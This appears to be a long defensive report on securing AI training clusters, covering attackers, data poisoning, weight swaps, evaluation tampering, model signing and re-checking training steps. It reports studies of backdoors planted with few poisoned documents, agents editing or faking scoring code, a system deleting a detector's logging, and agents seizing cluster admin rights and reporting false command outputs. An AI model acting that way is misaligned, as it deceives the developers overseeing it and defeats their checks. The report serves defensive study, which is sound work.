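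The ByteDance case is one of the grievance cases, whichever account of it is correct. It also suggests that deterrence can be weak. Tian lost his internship and, unless the appeal changes the result, owes 500,000 yuan. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company, valuing it at $200 million. Banerjee and Aarne's rating does not cover attacks that only slow a developer down. For those, a resentful colleague seems at least as likely to be responsible as a foreign state, because the colleague already has access and slowing down a developer takes little skill.

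The third possible attacker is a misaligned AI, a system that has developed goals its developer did not intend. It might tamper with the training of its successor to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne give no likelihood for this. They judge that current models probably lack the necessary abilities but may soon have them, and they note that AI companies already use models to write code and intend to give them more of their research work. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents became administrators of a cluster, which makes those abilities look less distant. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to shape a later model.

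Terrorist organizations are also rated moderately likely, with a lower chance of success than states. They might want to spread propaganda through a popular model or disable military systems. With small budgets and limited skills, they would probably resort to crude poisoning of public datasets, which does not require cluster access. Banerjee and Aarne add that AI tools for finding software flaws could narrow the skill gap.

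They doubt that criminals would tamper with models, because ransomware and data theft are easier and pay better. They do consider one profitable scheme, in which an attacker biases a model that financial firms rely on and trades ahead of its recommendations. The attacker would have to predict how much the model influenced real trades, time the purchases correctly and avoid the attention of regulators. Other financial crimes offer the same return with less work. The attacks on Ray, MLflow and LiteLLM fit this view, since the intruders mined cryptocurrency and collected credentials on machines where they might have done much more. But criminals also sell the access they steal, and a buyer may want to tamper with models even if the thief did not.

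## Which changes could go unnoticed

Whether a developer notices tampering depends largely on what the intruder changed. Altered weights differ from the saved copy, so comparing the two will reveal the change. Poisoned training data is harder to find, because it can look like the rest of the dataset and affect the model only in rare situations. Tampering with evaluations may be the most serious, since it can make a damaged or disloyal model look normal.

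### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. If someone edits a dataset after the developer has recorded its hash, checking the hash again exposes the edit. If the poison was already in the text when the developer collected it, the hash will still match, and the developer has to recognize the bad examples by their content in a dataset that may contain trillions of tokens.

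*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the simple backdoors tested, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however much data a model is trained on. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would have made large models fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and 0.1% of it would be an enormous amount to plant.

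The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

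The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining. They measured perplexity, which rises steeply when text turns into nonsense, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

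Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoors, so a tester who came close to guessing it would probably have seen nothing unusual.

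The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every model and backdoor. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and writing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than inserting subtle flaws into code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. An attack's success may not always depend on the number of poisoned documents, either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of fine-tuning attack, which gave models a hidden bias toward a person, country or religion, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000.

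A more dangerous behavior seems to need much more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent issue an attacker's command on its user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent. The attack counted as successful on a test prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. In a separate series with the weaker trigger, using one model at each poison level, success fell from 20.0% at the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which is still ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

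### How accurate a data filter would have to be

Developers filter out suspicious text before training. Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to show why even a very accurate filter might not be enough. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor.

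If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the dataset, in about 250,000 documents. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%, in about 25,000 documents. The poisoned documents in the original experiment were longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, and using that length raises both token counts by nearly half. Planting 250,000 documents would be a large campaign for one person, though they would still be a tiny part of the public web.

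The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. A complex backdoor could require far more, which would help the defender. The calculation also assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random, but an attacker who understood the filter could get more of them through. Filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned fine-tuning data that Draganov and colleagues produced, even when given a full description of the attack.

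Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never rejects good text, and they acknowledge that real filters do. If a filter removed one good token in a thousand from this dataset, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens. A stricter filter usually removes more good text, so a developer cannot simply keep tightening it until no poison gets through.

An intruder inside the cluster might weaken the filter and leave the raw data untouched, so hashes of the raw data would still match. To catch this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary tests, in which the developer includes known bad samples that a working filter should remove. If one gets through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

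Intruders and insiders might also reach the smaller private datasets that developers use after pretraining. Hu and colleagues describe this data as usually safe because companies select it privately, but Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check it less strictly for that reason. Banerjee and Aarne's view is more useful when someone has broken into the cluster, because private storage offers little protection against someone who already has access to it.

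### Changed weights

Tampering with weights usually leaves better evidence than tampering with data, because developers save copies of the weights throughout training. Crude damage is easy to see in these copies. If an intruder sets many weights to zero, anyone can count the zeros in the saved file. If an intruder adds random noise, a developer can detect it by measuring the loss again on the saved checkpoint and comparing it with the log.

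Jumps in the training loss are weaker evidence of tampering, because they also happen in honest runs. *K2-Horizon* used a monitor that restarted training from an earlier checkpoint when losses stayed high. An automatic rollback like this might repair crude tampering without anyone learning of it. Keeping the rejected checkpoint, at least until someone has compared it with the log, would preserve the evidence.

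Replacing the whole model is more worrying, because ordinary tests measure how capable a model is, and a separately trained replacement may be just as capable as the original. After pretraining, the models with 4 billion weights that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. A developer who received a poisoned model in place of the clean one would have had no reason to suspect the swap from those results.

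Comparing file hashes immediately detects a replaced model, even one that is very hard to detect by talking to it. The comparison has to use the hash of the right version, though. Developers often convert approved weights to lower precision before serving them, which changes the file's hash. Unless they record a hash for each approved version, mismatches will be routine and staff will learn to ignore them.

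The check also has to cover the model served to users. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that replacing a deployed model with a disloyal one could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The author suspects that leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent such a swap. If so, a company could thoroughly audit one model and still serve users a different, unaudited one.

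### Altered evaluations

Developers detect bad data and damaged weights mostly by testing the model, so an intruder who alters the tests makes every other kind of tampering harder to detect. If a sabotaged model falsely passes, the developer could release it to users. If the intruder falsifies the record of past scores, an investigator could misidentify the checkpoint where the trouble began, and the developer could restore a bad one.

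The intruder might change the code that runs the test, the list of correct answers or the recorded score. If the intruder changes the code or the answers, the changed file no longer matches its hash, and the same model gets a different score when tested with an untouched copy. If the intruder changes the recorded score, repeating the test on the saved checkpoint should reveal the difference. This is practical because a test usually takes far less compute than the training that produced the model. As with a repeated training step, the second test needs its own clean copy of the code and the answers.

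*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tried these checks on AI agents built on two small language models. The agents worked on three machine-learning tasks, such as sorting images and predicting credit risk, with instructions to improve the score. They could edit the files in their workspace, including the scoring code, but nobody suggested that they tamper with it. In about half of the runs, they changed or tried to change how the score was calculated or reported. The study used two agent designs equally often, so one of them may account for most of those attempts. The study also counted any edit to the main scoring script as an attempt, whatever the agent's reason.

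Atinafu and Cohen hashed the scoring code and recalculated the score with a clean copy outside the agents' workspace. When they used only the outside score, changes to the agents' copy no longer had any effect. This protection made the agents' runs take roughly 25% to 31% longer. A difference between the two scores is not enough to prove tampering, because the scores also disagreed in control runs where the agent changed nothing (7 of 120 with one language model and 4 of 120 with the other). Atinafu and Cohen classified these cases as inconclusive and counted a run as tampering only when there was direct evidence, such as a changed hash.

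A score can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with the test. If the training program has access to the answers, the model may learn them and score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In the same study, scripted attacks of this kind succeeded every time when the researchers protected only the scoring code. Evidence of the attacks appeared in the record of which files the training program had opened. Blocking access to the test files during training stopped the attacks but did not protect the scoring code, so a developer needs both defenses.

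Protecting the test and its answers may not be enough if an intruder can change the data a detector receives. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a candidate version of an AI system removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without correcting the behavior the detector was meant to catch. The detector could have been working perfectly and still missed that behavior, so an empty log is reassuring only if the developer knows that logging was still on.

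In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, an agent replaced a trusted evaluation image in the package store, although OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the replacement. Greenblatt, summarizing the outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports deliberately false command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found the ones they saw easy to notice, and they saw no successful edit to the underlying record. The agents were working from inside the evaluation, whereas a cluster administrator might have access to the test files, the jobs that run them and the stored scores, and could make all three agree.

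### What capability tests reveal

Sabotage tends to be easier to find than subversion because it usually harms abilities that capability tests measure, such as mathematics or programming. Banerjee and Aarne consider such damage relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring.

Noticing tampering from a model's performance depends on knowing how good the model should have been. A sudden fall between two checkpoints is easy to see, but a new model that is slightly worse than its developer hoped might just have had poor settings or unsuitable data. Tests also can't find sabotage that only wastes time, because the finished model may still work well. In the ByteDance dispute, former colleagues describe months of debugging before anyone suspected a person, and the useful evidence was login records and altered code.

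Someone who subverts a model usually wants it to keep performing well, since a model that fails its tests will never reach the intended victims. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) measured how far a model's behavior could differ from its test results. The researchers added a hidden instruction to a model's prompt to act harmfully when a particular trigger appeared. On an ordinary set of tests without the trigger, the altered system made the same decision as the clean one every time, and both caused harm 13.3% of the time. On inputs containing the trigger, the altered system caused harm 81% of the time.

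In the paper's experiment on models of different ability, more capable models carried out the hidden instruction more reliably, though the exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only 58 triggered inputs. More capable AI evaluators also accepted more of the altered outputs. These results suggest that better models will not solve the problem by themselves. The tampering was in the prompt, so a hash of the weights would also have matched. To confirm that users are getting the approved system, a developer has to check its standing instructions as well as its weights.

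The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were similarly hard to notice. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the attack prompts without the trigger. A developer could run a long series of normal tests and find nothing, although methods that examine the model's internals might do better.

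A backdoor leaves a trace when it is used, because the agent has to issue the command whatever the trigger was. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run and asking a person to approve risky ones. This works well when the harmful action is as distinct as downloading and running a program. It would be less effective against a model that wrote slightly insecure code or gave biased advice, because each answer could pass for an ordinary mistake.

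### How practical subversion is today

Researchers have planted simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models, sometimes with very little data. It is less certain that an attacker could plant a useful, reliable backdoor in a leading model.

Someone who publishes poisoned text on the internet doesn't know whether a developer will collect it, whether it will pass the filters or what the model will learn from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. An intruder inside the cluster avoids some of this uncertainty because they can see which data the developer selected and perhaps how the filters work. But they still can't easily find out in advance how the poison will affect a large model, because that would require a comparable training run.

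Later training might also remove a backdoor, though experimental results are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor while teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples was enough for the attack to work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor. In the experiments on command-line agents, by contrast, the strongest backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after clean preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

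Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection, which concerns helpful and harmless answers. That data deals directly with harmful requests, the subject of the backdoor that disappeared, but probably contains little about running commands. This may explain the difference, although the two teams also planted their backdoors at different stages. If it does, later training removes a backdoor mainly when the training data covers the same behavior, so a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't count on later training to remove it.

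The evidence on model size also conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the stronger trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a milder effect, a preference for whatever the planted text favored. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The two studies measured different behaviors, and both used models far smaller than the leading ones. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the computing power to test this.

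Hidden loyalties are harder to judge. The Forethought note from January 2026 estimates that behavioral tests could probably catch one at that time. It also argues that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne think behavioral tests are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. Both views can be right if the loyalty is always active, because testers then have many chances to notice it, whereas a backdoor may never activate during testing. A loyalty that activates only with a password would be as hard to find as any other backdoor.

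No developer has publicly confirmed that someone secretly subverted one of its leading models. The closest reported case involves the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so it does not independently confirm the claim. The case also involved public data, not access to a training cluster.

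The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that subversion is difficult or unattractive, and the intruders found so far mostly wanted money or computing power. The lack of cases would be stronger evidence if developers routinely ran checks that could find a good backdoor. An attacker who already controls a cluster would probably find it most practical to replace a finished model, because they can test the replacement before installing it. Replacement is also the easiest method to detect, as long as someone compares the hash of the model in use with a recorded hash that the attacker could not change.

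## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Comparing a model's hash with the recorded one helps only if an intruder could not have changed the record too. Digital signatures and public logs protect that record, and they work well for a finished model. A training run is harder to protect because its weights change constantly and because the cluster, which an intruder might control, produces both the checkpoints and their records.

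### Signing and checking a model

A hash has the same length whatever the size of the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. A good hash function makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash.

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the vocabulary it uses to read text. Signing each file separately would slow checking and not show that the files belong together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing every file's hash in a manifest, much as a container image does, and signing the manifest once.

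The developer signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files don't change. A recipient first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer, then hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI advises doing this just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check.

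OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, follows this design. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that developers can use it with company certificates, plain keys or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore avoids keys that stay valid for years, which an intruder could copy and use until someone noticed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job would sign a model:

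1. The job sends Sigstore's certificate authority a login token that identifies the job or its developer.
2. The authority issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job hashes the model's files and signs the manifest.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which returns a proof that it contains the entry.
5. The job uploads the certificate and the proof along with the model. Anyone can check them later, even after the certificate has expired.

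### A checkpoint in 1,024 parts

With an ordinary hash, someone checking one layer of a model has to read the whole file. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets them check a single part.

The weights of the largest *K2-Horizon* model fill 750 gigabytes. Its developer can split the file into 1,024 parts of about 732 megabytes, hash each part, and then hash the results in neighboring pairs, which leaves 512 hashes. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so after ten rounds only one remains, called the root. The developer then signs the root.

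To check part 1, a checker hashes it and obtains ten more hashes from the tree. These cover part 2, parts 3–4, parts 5–8 and so on, with each range twice as long as the last, up to parts 513–1,024. The checker combines the hash of part 1 with the hash of part 2 to get the hash for parts 1–2, then combines that with the next hash to get the hash for parts 1–4, and continues in the same way. The tenth combination gives the root. If this root matches the signed one, part 1 is unchanged.

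The ten hashes take up only 320 bytes, and doubling the number of parts adds just one more. They can come from a server that the checker doesn't trust, because a false hash would produce the wrong root. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for logging website certificates, also adds a different marker byte when hashing a part than when hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

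Hash trees also save time because many processors can hash different parts of a tree at once, whereas an ordinary hash function works through a file from start to finish. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, the largest *K2-Horizon* model would take roughly one to two hours, which is inconvenient for a team that saves a checkpoint every 250 steps. The Sentry system hashes the parts of a tree in parallel on GPUs, and it authenticated models up to 269 times faster than the paper's comparison method.

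### What a valid check establishes

| Tool | A successful check establishes | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The bytes match the reference | Whether the reference was sound |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved these bytes | Whether the holder was honest, or a thief |
| Provenance record | What its signer stated about how the file was made | Whether the statement is true |
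| Transparency log | An entry exists and nobody has changed it since | Whether anyone looked at it |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine started with | What happened on the machine afterward |

The Coalition for Secure AI treats every signed statement about a model as a claim "as attested by identity A". The claim may concern the model file's hash, the process and inputs that produced the model, or a property such as a benchmark score. Users of the model have to decide which signers to trust, and can stop trusting one who turns out to have lied.

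A provenance record deserves more trust if the program it describes could not have written it. SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, grades records partly on this basis. SLSA's *Build* describes Level 1 records as "trivial to bypass or forge", and they may be unsigned. At Level 2, a hosted build service writes and signs the record, which exposes changes made after the build and deters employees who could lose their jobs for tampering. At Level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps. An insider, or someone with a stolen password, would then need to exploit a flaw in the service to forge a record.

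Level 3 would be hard to reach with common cluster software, because Ray does not isolate jobs and ordinary Kubernetes users can often read stored secrets. If the signing key is among those secrets, a tampered training program could sign its own false record.

AI models also fit poorly into records designed for software. A model may descend from several datasets and earlier models that belong to different companies, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither SLSA nor in-toto, a related record format, can represent such a lineage. They also consider a model's record harder to check than a program's. An outsider can test the provenance of an ordinary program by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. In continuous rebuild tests, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical. Training rarely repeats exactly, so a hash can confirm that a checkpoint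 is the one named in the record, but not that the recorded procedure produced it.

### Public logs and the people who watch them

If an intruder signs a false model in a company's name and sends it to one customer, the company may never find out. A transparency log makes such a signature visible to everyone. The log's operator can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones without leaving evidence.

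The evidence comes from a hash tree over all the log's entries. When the log grows, the operator publishes the tree's new root and can supply a few hashes that prove the old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. This proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log with a million entries, according to the formula given by Laurie and colleagues.

The log accepts any entry if the signer's identity is verified, even a malicious one. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, therefore stresses that somebody has to monitor it. The company has been preparing a tool that watches Sigstore's log, Rekor, and alerts developers when someone unexpectedly signs with their identity. For a model developer, an alert about a signature that no one on the team made could be the first sign of an intrusion.

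A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, as Laurie and colleagues warn. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that the log they see has only had entries added, with none changed or removed. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced a redesigned log with built-in witnessing.

Competitors could also see from public entries when a company signed its models. The OpenSSF format works with private Sigstore installations, which avoid this. But a private log loses much of its value if the cluster's administrators also run it. Sending each new root hash to an outside auditor would restore some of that value. A root hash is 32 bytes and does not expose the weights.

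### Who signs model weights

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OpenSSF signature. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates the catalog's adoption to July 2025, so the two sources may be counting from different stages of the rollout. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped create the format, describes Google's model-sharing site Kaggle as adopting it, but this doesn't show that most models on Kaggle are signed.

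There appears to be no public count of signed models. When the signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reported that nothing on open sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended to train. Published signatures also reveal little about whether companies sign the checkpoints inside their own clusters, where an intruder could do the most lasting damage.

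The nearest thing to an ecosystem-wide figure measures how well people document the conversion of models to compressed GGUF files, a format used to run models on personal computers. Usually a third party has converted the developer's weights to lower precision, so the developer's signature no longer matches the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable model files. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and expect identical bytes.

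This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the result. The source weights were available for 148 of the 198. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information. They then supplied two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision of each block of weights. With these, seven of eight files matched exactly.

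A third party could sign the compressed file, but a dishonest one could also sign a backdoored file. Accepting files that almost match is risky too. Liu and Tsai found that harmless differences between computers could hide small alterations to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit. Exact matching is a better goal, and it may be possible with little loss of accuracy. A single compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested, while a standard measure of the model's prediction error rose by only 0.06%.

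A company that compresses its own models before serving them has an easier task, because it controls both files. It can keep the compiler settings constant, repeat the conversion on a separate machine, and sign the compressed version only if the two results match.

### Government guidance on training data

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends hashing datasets to detect changes in storage or transit. It asks organizations to sign the original data and have each person who revises it sign the revision, using quantum-resistant signatures. It also recommends a signed, append-only database of where data came from and how it changed, so that no one person can secretly rewrite that history.

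If one engineer's account turned out to be compromised, investigators could use the signed revision history to find the changes signed with that account and examine those first. If the database recorded only the latest version, they would have to search the whole dataset.

The agencies also tell organizations to check data for malicious content, as far as possible, before signing it on arrival. The check may miss a few hundred poisoned documents, which can be enough for a simple backdoor, and the signature would then cover them too. The advice is primarily for organizations that use AI in their daily work, and it covers datasets in much more detail than checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US standards agency, NIST, write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance for AI systems throughout their development.

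### Weights that change at every step

Training has no fixed reference hash to check against, so Banerjee and Aarne consider recording everything involved in a step, including the weights before and after, the gradients, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to overwhelm storage. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, storing the weights alone for the 250 steps between two checkpoints would take about 188 terabytes.

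Keeping only a hash for each step would take almost no storage. The hash would commit the developer to a particular result, and an investigator who later repeated the step exactly could compare the new hash with the stored one. A hash could not restore lost weights or show that the step was correct.

Developers can also shorten the time a checkpoint goes unsigned. The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Sentry goes further by hashing and signing the weights in GPU memory, before they reach a disk. If an intruder then changed the saved file, the signature would no longer match.

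Sentry copies the private signing key into GPU memory to do this. Someone who fully controlled the machine might be able to steal the key, or change the weights before Sentry hashed them. Gan and Ghodsi exclude both possibilities by assuming the signing machine is secure. They designed Sentry to catch tampering in transit, in storage or on a model-sharing site, and it protects much less well against an intruder who already runs the training job.

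### A valid signature on a bad checkpoint

A compromised cluster can sign a bad checkpoint with a valid key or write a false record of how it was made. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents similarly used a stolen key to issue themselves valid credentials. Sigstore's short-lived certificates would make a stolen key useless within minutes or hours, but an intruder who controls the training job can request a new certificate in the job's name.

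A developer can prevent theft of the signing key by keeping it on a separate service, which receives a hash from the cluster and returns a signature. The service would still sign a bad checkpoint on request unless it checked something else, such as who started the job. Recording hashes in an outside log protects earlier checkpoints. If a checkpoint's hash was logged in January, an intruder who arrives in March cannot replace the checkpoint without creating a mismatch with the logged hash. Append-only storage, such as the write-once storage some cloud services offer, can protect the full provenance records in the same way.

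The Coalition for Secure AI argues that hiding an attack becomes much harder when the intruder has to compromise several parties, such as both the training system and the certificate authority. That depends on how separate the parties are. If the same administrator account controls the cluster, the signing service and the log, an intruder needs only that account to hide the attack.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring two people to approve changes to datasets, updates to the filters that remove bad data, and the deployment of a model. Before a release, someone should independently confirm that the installed model matches the approved checkpoint. The log should record who approved the release, what tests the model passed and how it is supposed to behave.

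It would be impractical for two people to approve every checkpoint, and they couldn't judge a checkpoint from its hash. Requiring approval for changes to code and data would work better, although the workload is considerable. At ByteDance, engineers deliberately stopped training to make such changes about a hundred times a day across all jobs. Many companies already ask a second engineer to review code, so most of the extra work may be making sure that a job can't start with unreviewed changes. Two approvers can also make the same mistake if both rely on test scores that an intruder has altered.

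Hardware attestation reduces reliance on the cluster's own reports of what it is running. The processor signs a record of the running software with a key that the software cannot reach. The signing service could therefore refuse requests from any machine that had started unapproved software, even if a cluster administrator had ordered the change. This check would not prevent approved software from training on poisoned data.

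### Tracing an output to the model that produced it

Chantasantitam and colleagues designed EVOLVE, a proposal for verifiable output lineage, for intrusions that happen after startup. They assume an attacker who controls the host computer and everything else outside the protected virtual machine, and who may also exploit a bug in the AI software inside it to run code in an unintended order or overwrite data. EVOLVE relies on the processor and its firmware being sound, and it does not cover physical attacks, service outages or secrets leaked through side channels such as timing.

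The method gives each model on the machine its own region of memory, so EVOLVE's monitor can identify which model's code is trying to write to the answer. The monitor also checks jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs, and it blocks the AI software from changing the monitor's records.

Four flags summarize the result by recording whether the requested model started, whether it finished, whether any forbidden write occurred and whether any forbidden jump occurred. The user should reject the answer if any flag indicates a problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the small functions making these checks meet their specifications, but the proof does not cover the rest of the monitor.

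Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown depends on how much computing a model does between writes. In the worst case, a request to a small neural network took 3.73 times as long. A request to one of the larger networks, which computes more between writes, took only 1.31 times as long, although its delay of 1.9 milliseconds was the longest. Building the software took 15% to 18% longer, but the developer builds it only once per deployment.

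EVOLVE can't yet protect a large training run. The largest model in the tests took up 29 megabytes. The monitor cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating system kernel, which the current design does not support. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest eventually combining EVOLVE with Sentry. Sentry would check the weights as they load, and EVOLVE would check the inference or training that uses them.

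## Checking the training computation itself

A hash stored after each training step commits the developer to a result, but the result could still be wrong. The most direct check is to repeat the step on another machine and compare the results.

### Repeating a step

A training step starts from the current weights, a batch of data and the optimizer state, which holds running averages of past gradients. It also depends on the settings and on a random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices. The step produces new weights and a new optimizer state:

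(Wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(Wₜ, sₜ, dₜ, c, r)

Here W is the weights, s the optimizer state, d the data, c the settings, r the seed and f the training program. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, has no optimizer state. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write that method as Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient averaged over the batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction.

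If the developer recorded all these inputs, a checker can load them on a clean machine, run f and compare the new weights with the recorded ones. If the weights don't match, the data, the program or the saved weights differ from the record, or a faulty chip made an error. A match shows that the recorded program turns the recorded inputs into the recorded result, but not that the inputs were good, because the weights will also match when the recorded batch contains a poisoned document.

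Developers rarely save the full weights at every step, so in practice a checker repeats a segment, meaning all the steps from one checkpoint to the next. The checkpoint that the job loads at the start of a segment should also have the same hash as the one it saved at the end of the previous segment, and a checker can confirm this for the whole run with little computation. Comparing hashes catches a swapped checkpoint, but only repeating a segment will reveal altered training inside it. Later segments will all repeat correctly, because they start from the altered weights.

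### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format common in AI. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But adding 1 to −65,504 first gives −65,504 again, because the format can't represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

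A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models combine the parts differently. In another of Badash and colleagues' examples, multiplying the same two short lists of numbers gave 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100.

A single GPU usually gives the same result when it repeats a calculation. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the software and the shape of the inputs normally fix the order of additions on identical hardware, except in programs that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's software chooses among many versions of the same calculation depending on the chip and the size of the matrices, and that nothing makes two kinds of chip use the same version.

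A checker with different hardware therefore cannot require identical weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) sets out the usual rule, which accepts a recorded step if the distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones is at most a tolerance, ε.

The tolerance has to be large enough to allow differences that arise without tampering, so it also allows deliberate changes of the same size. Small changes can add up over a run, because the checker applies the tolerance to each segment separately. Badash and colleagues note that no formal guarantee supports the practice of ignoring small differences, and that nobody has shown it to be safe against someone who deliberately exploits them. Shorter segments allow a smaller tolerance, because each repeat starts from recorded weights and rounding errors have less time to grow, but they require storing more checkpoints.

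### Getting rid of the tolerance

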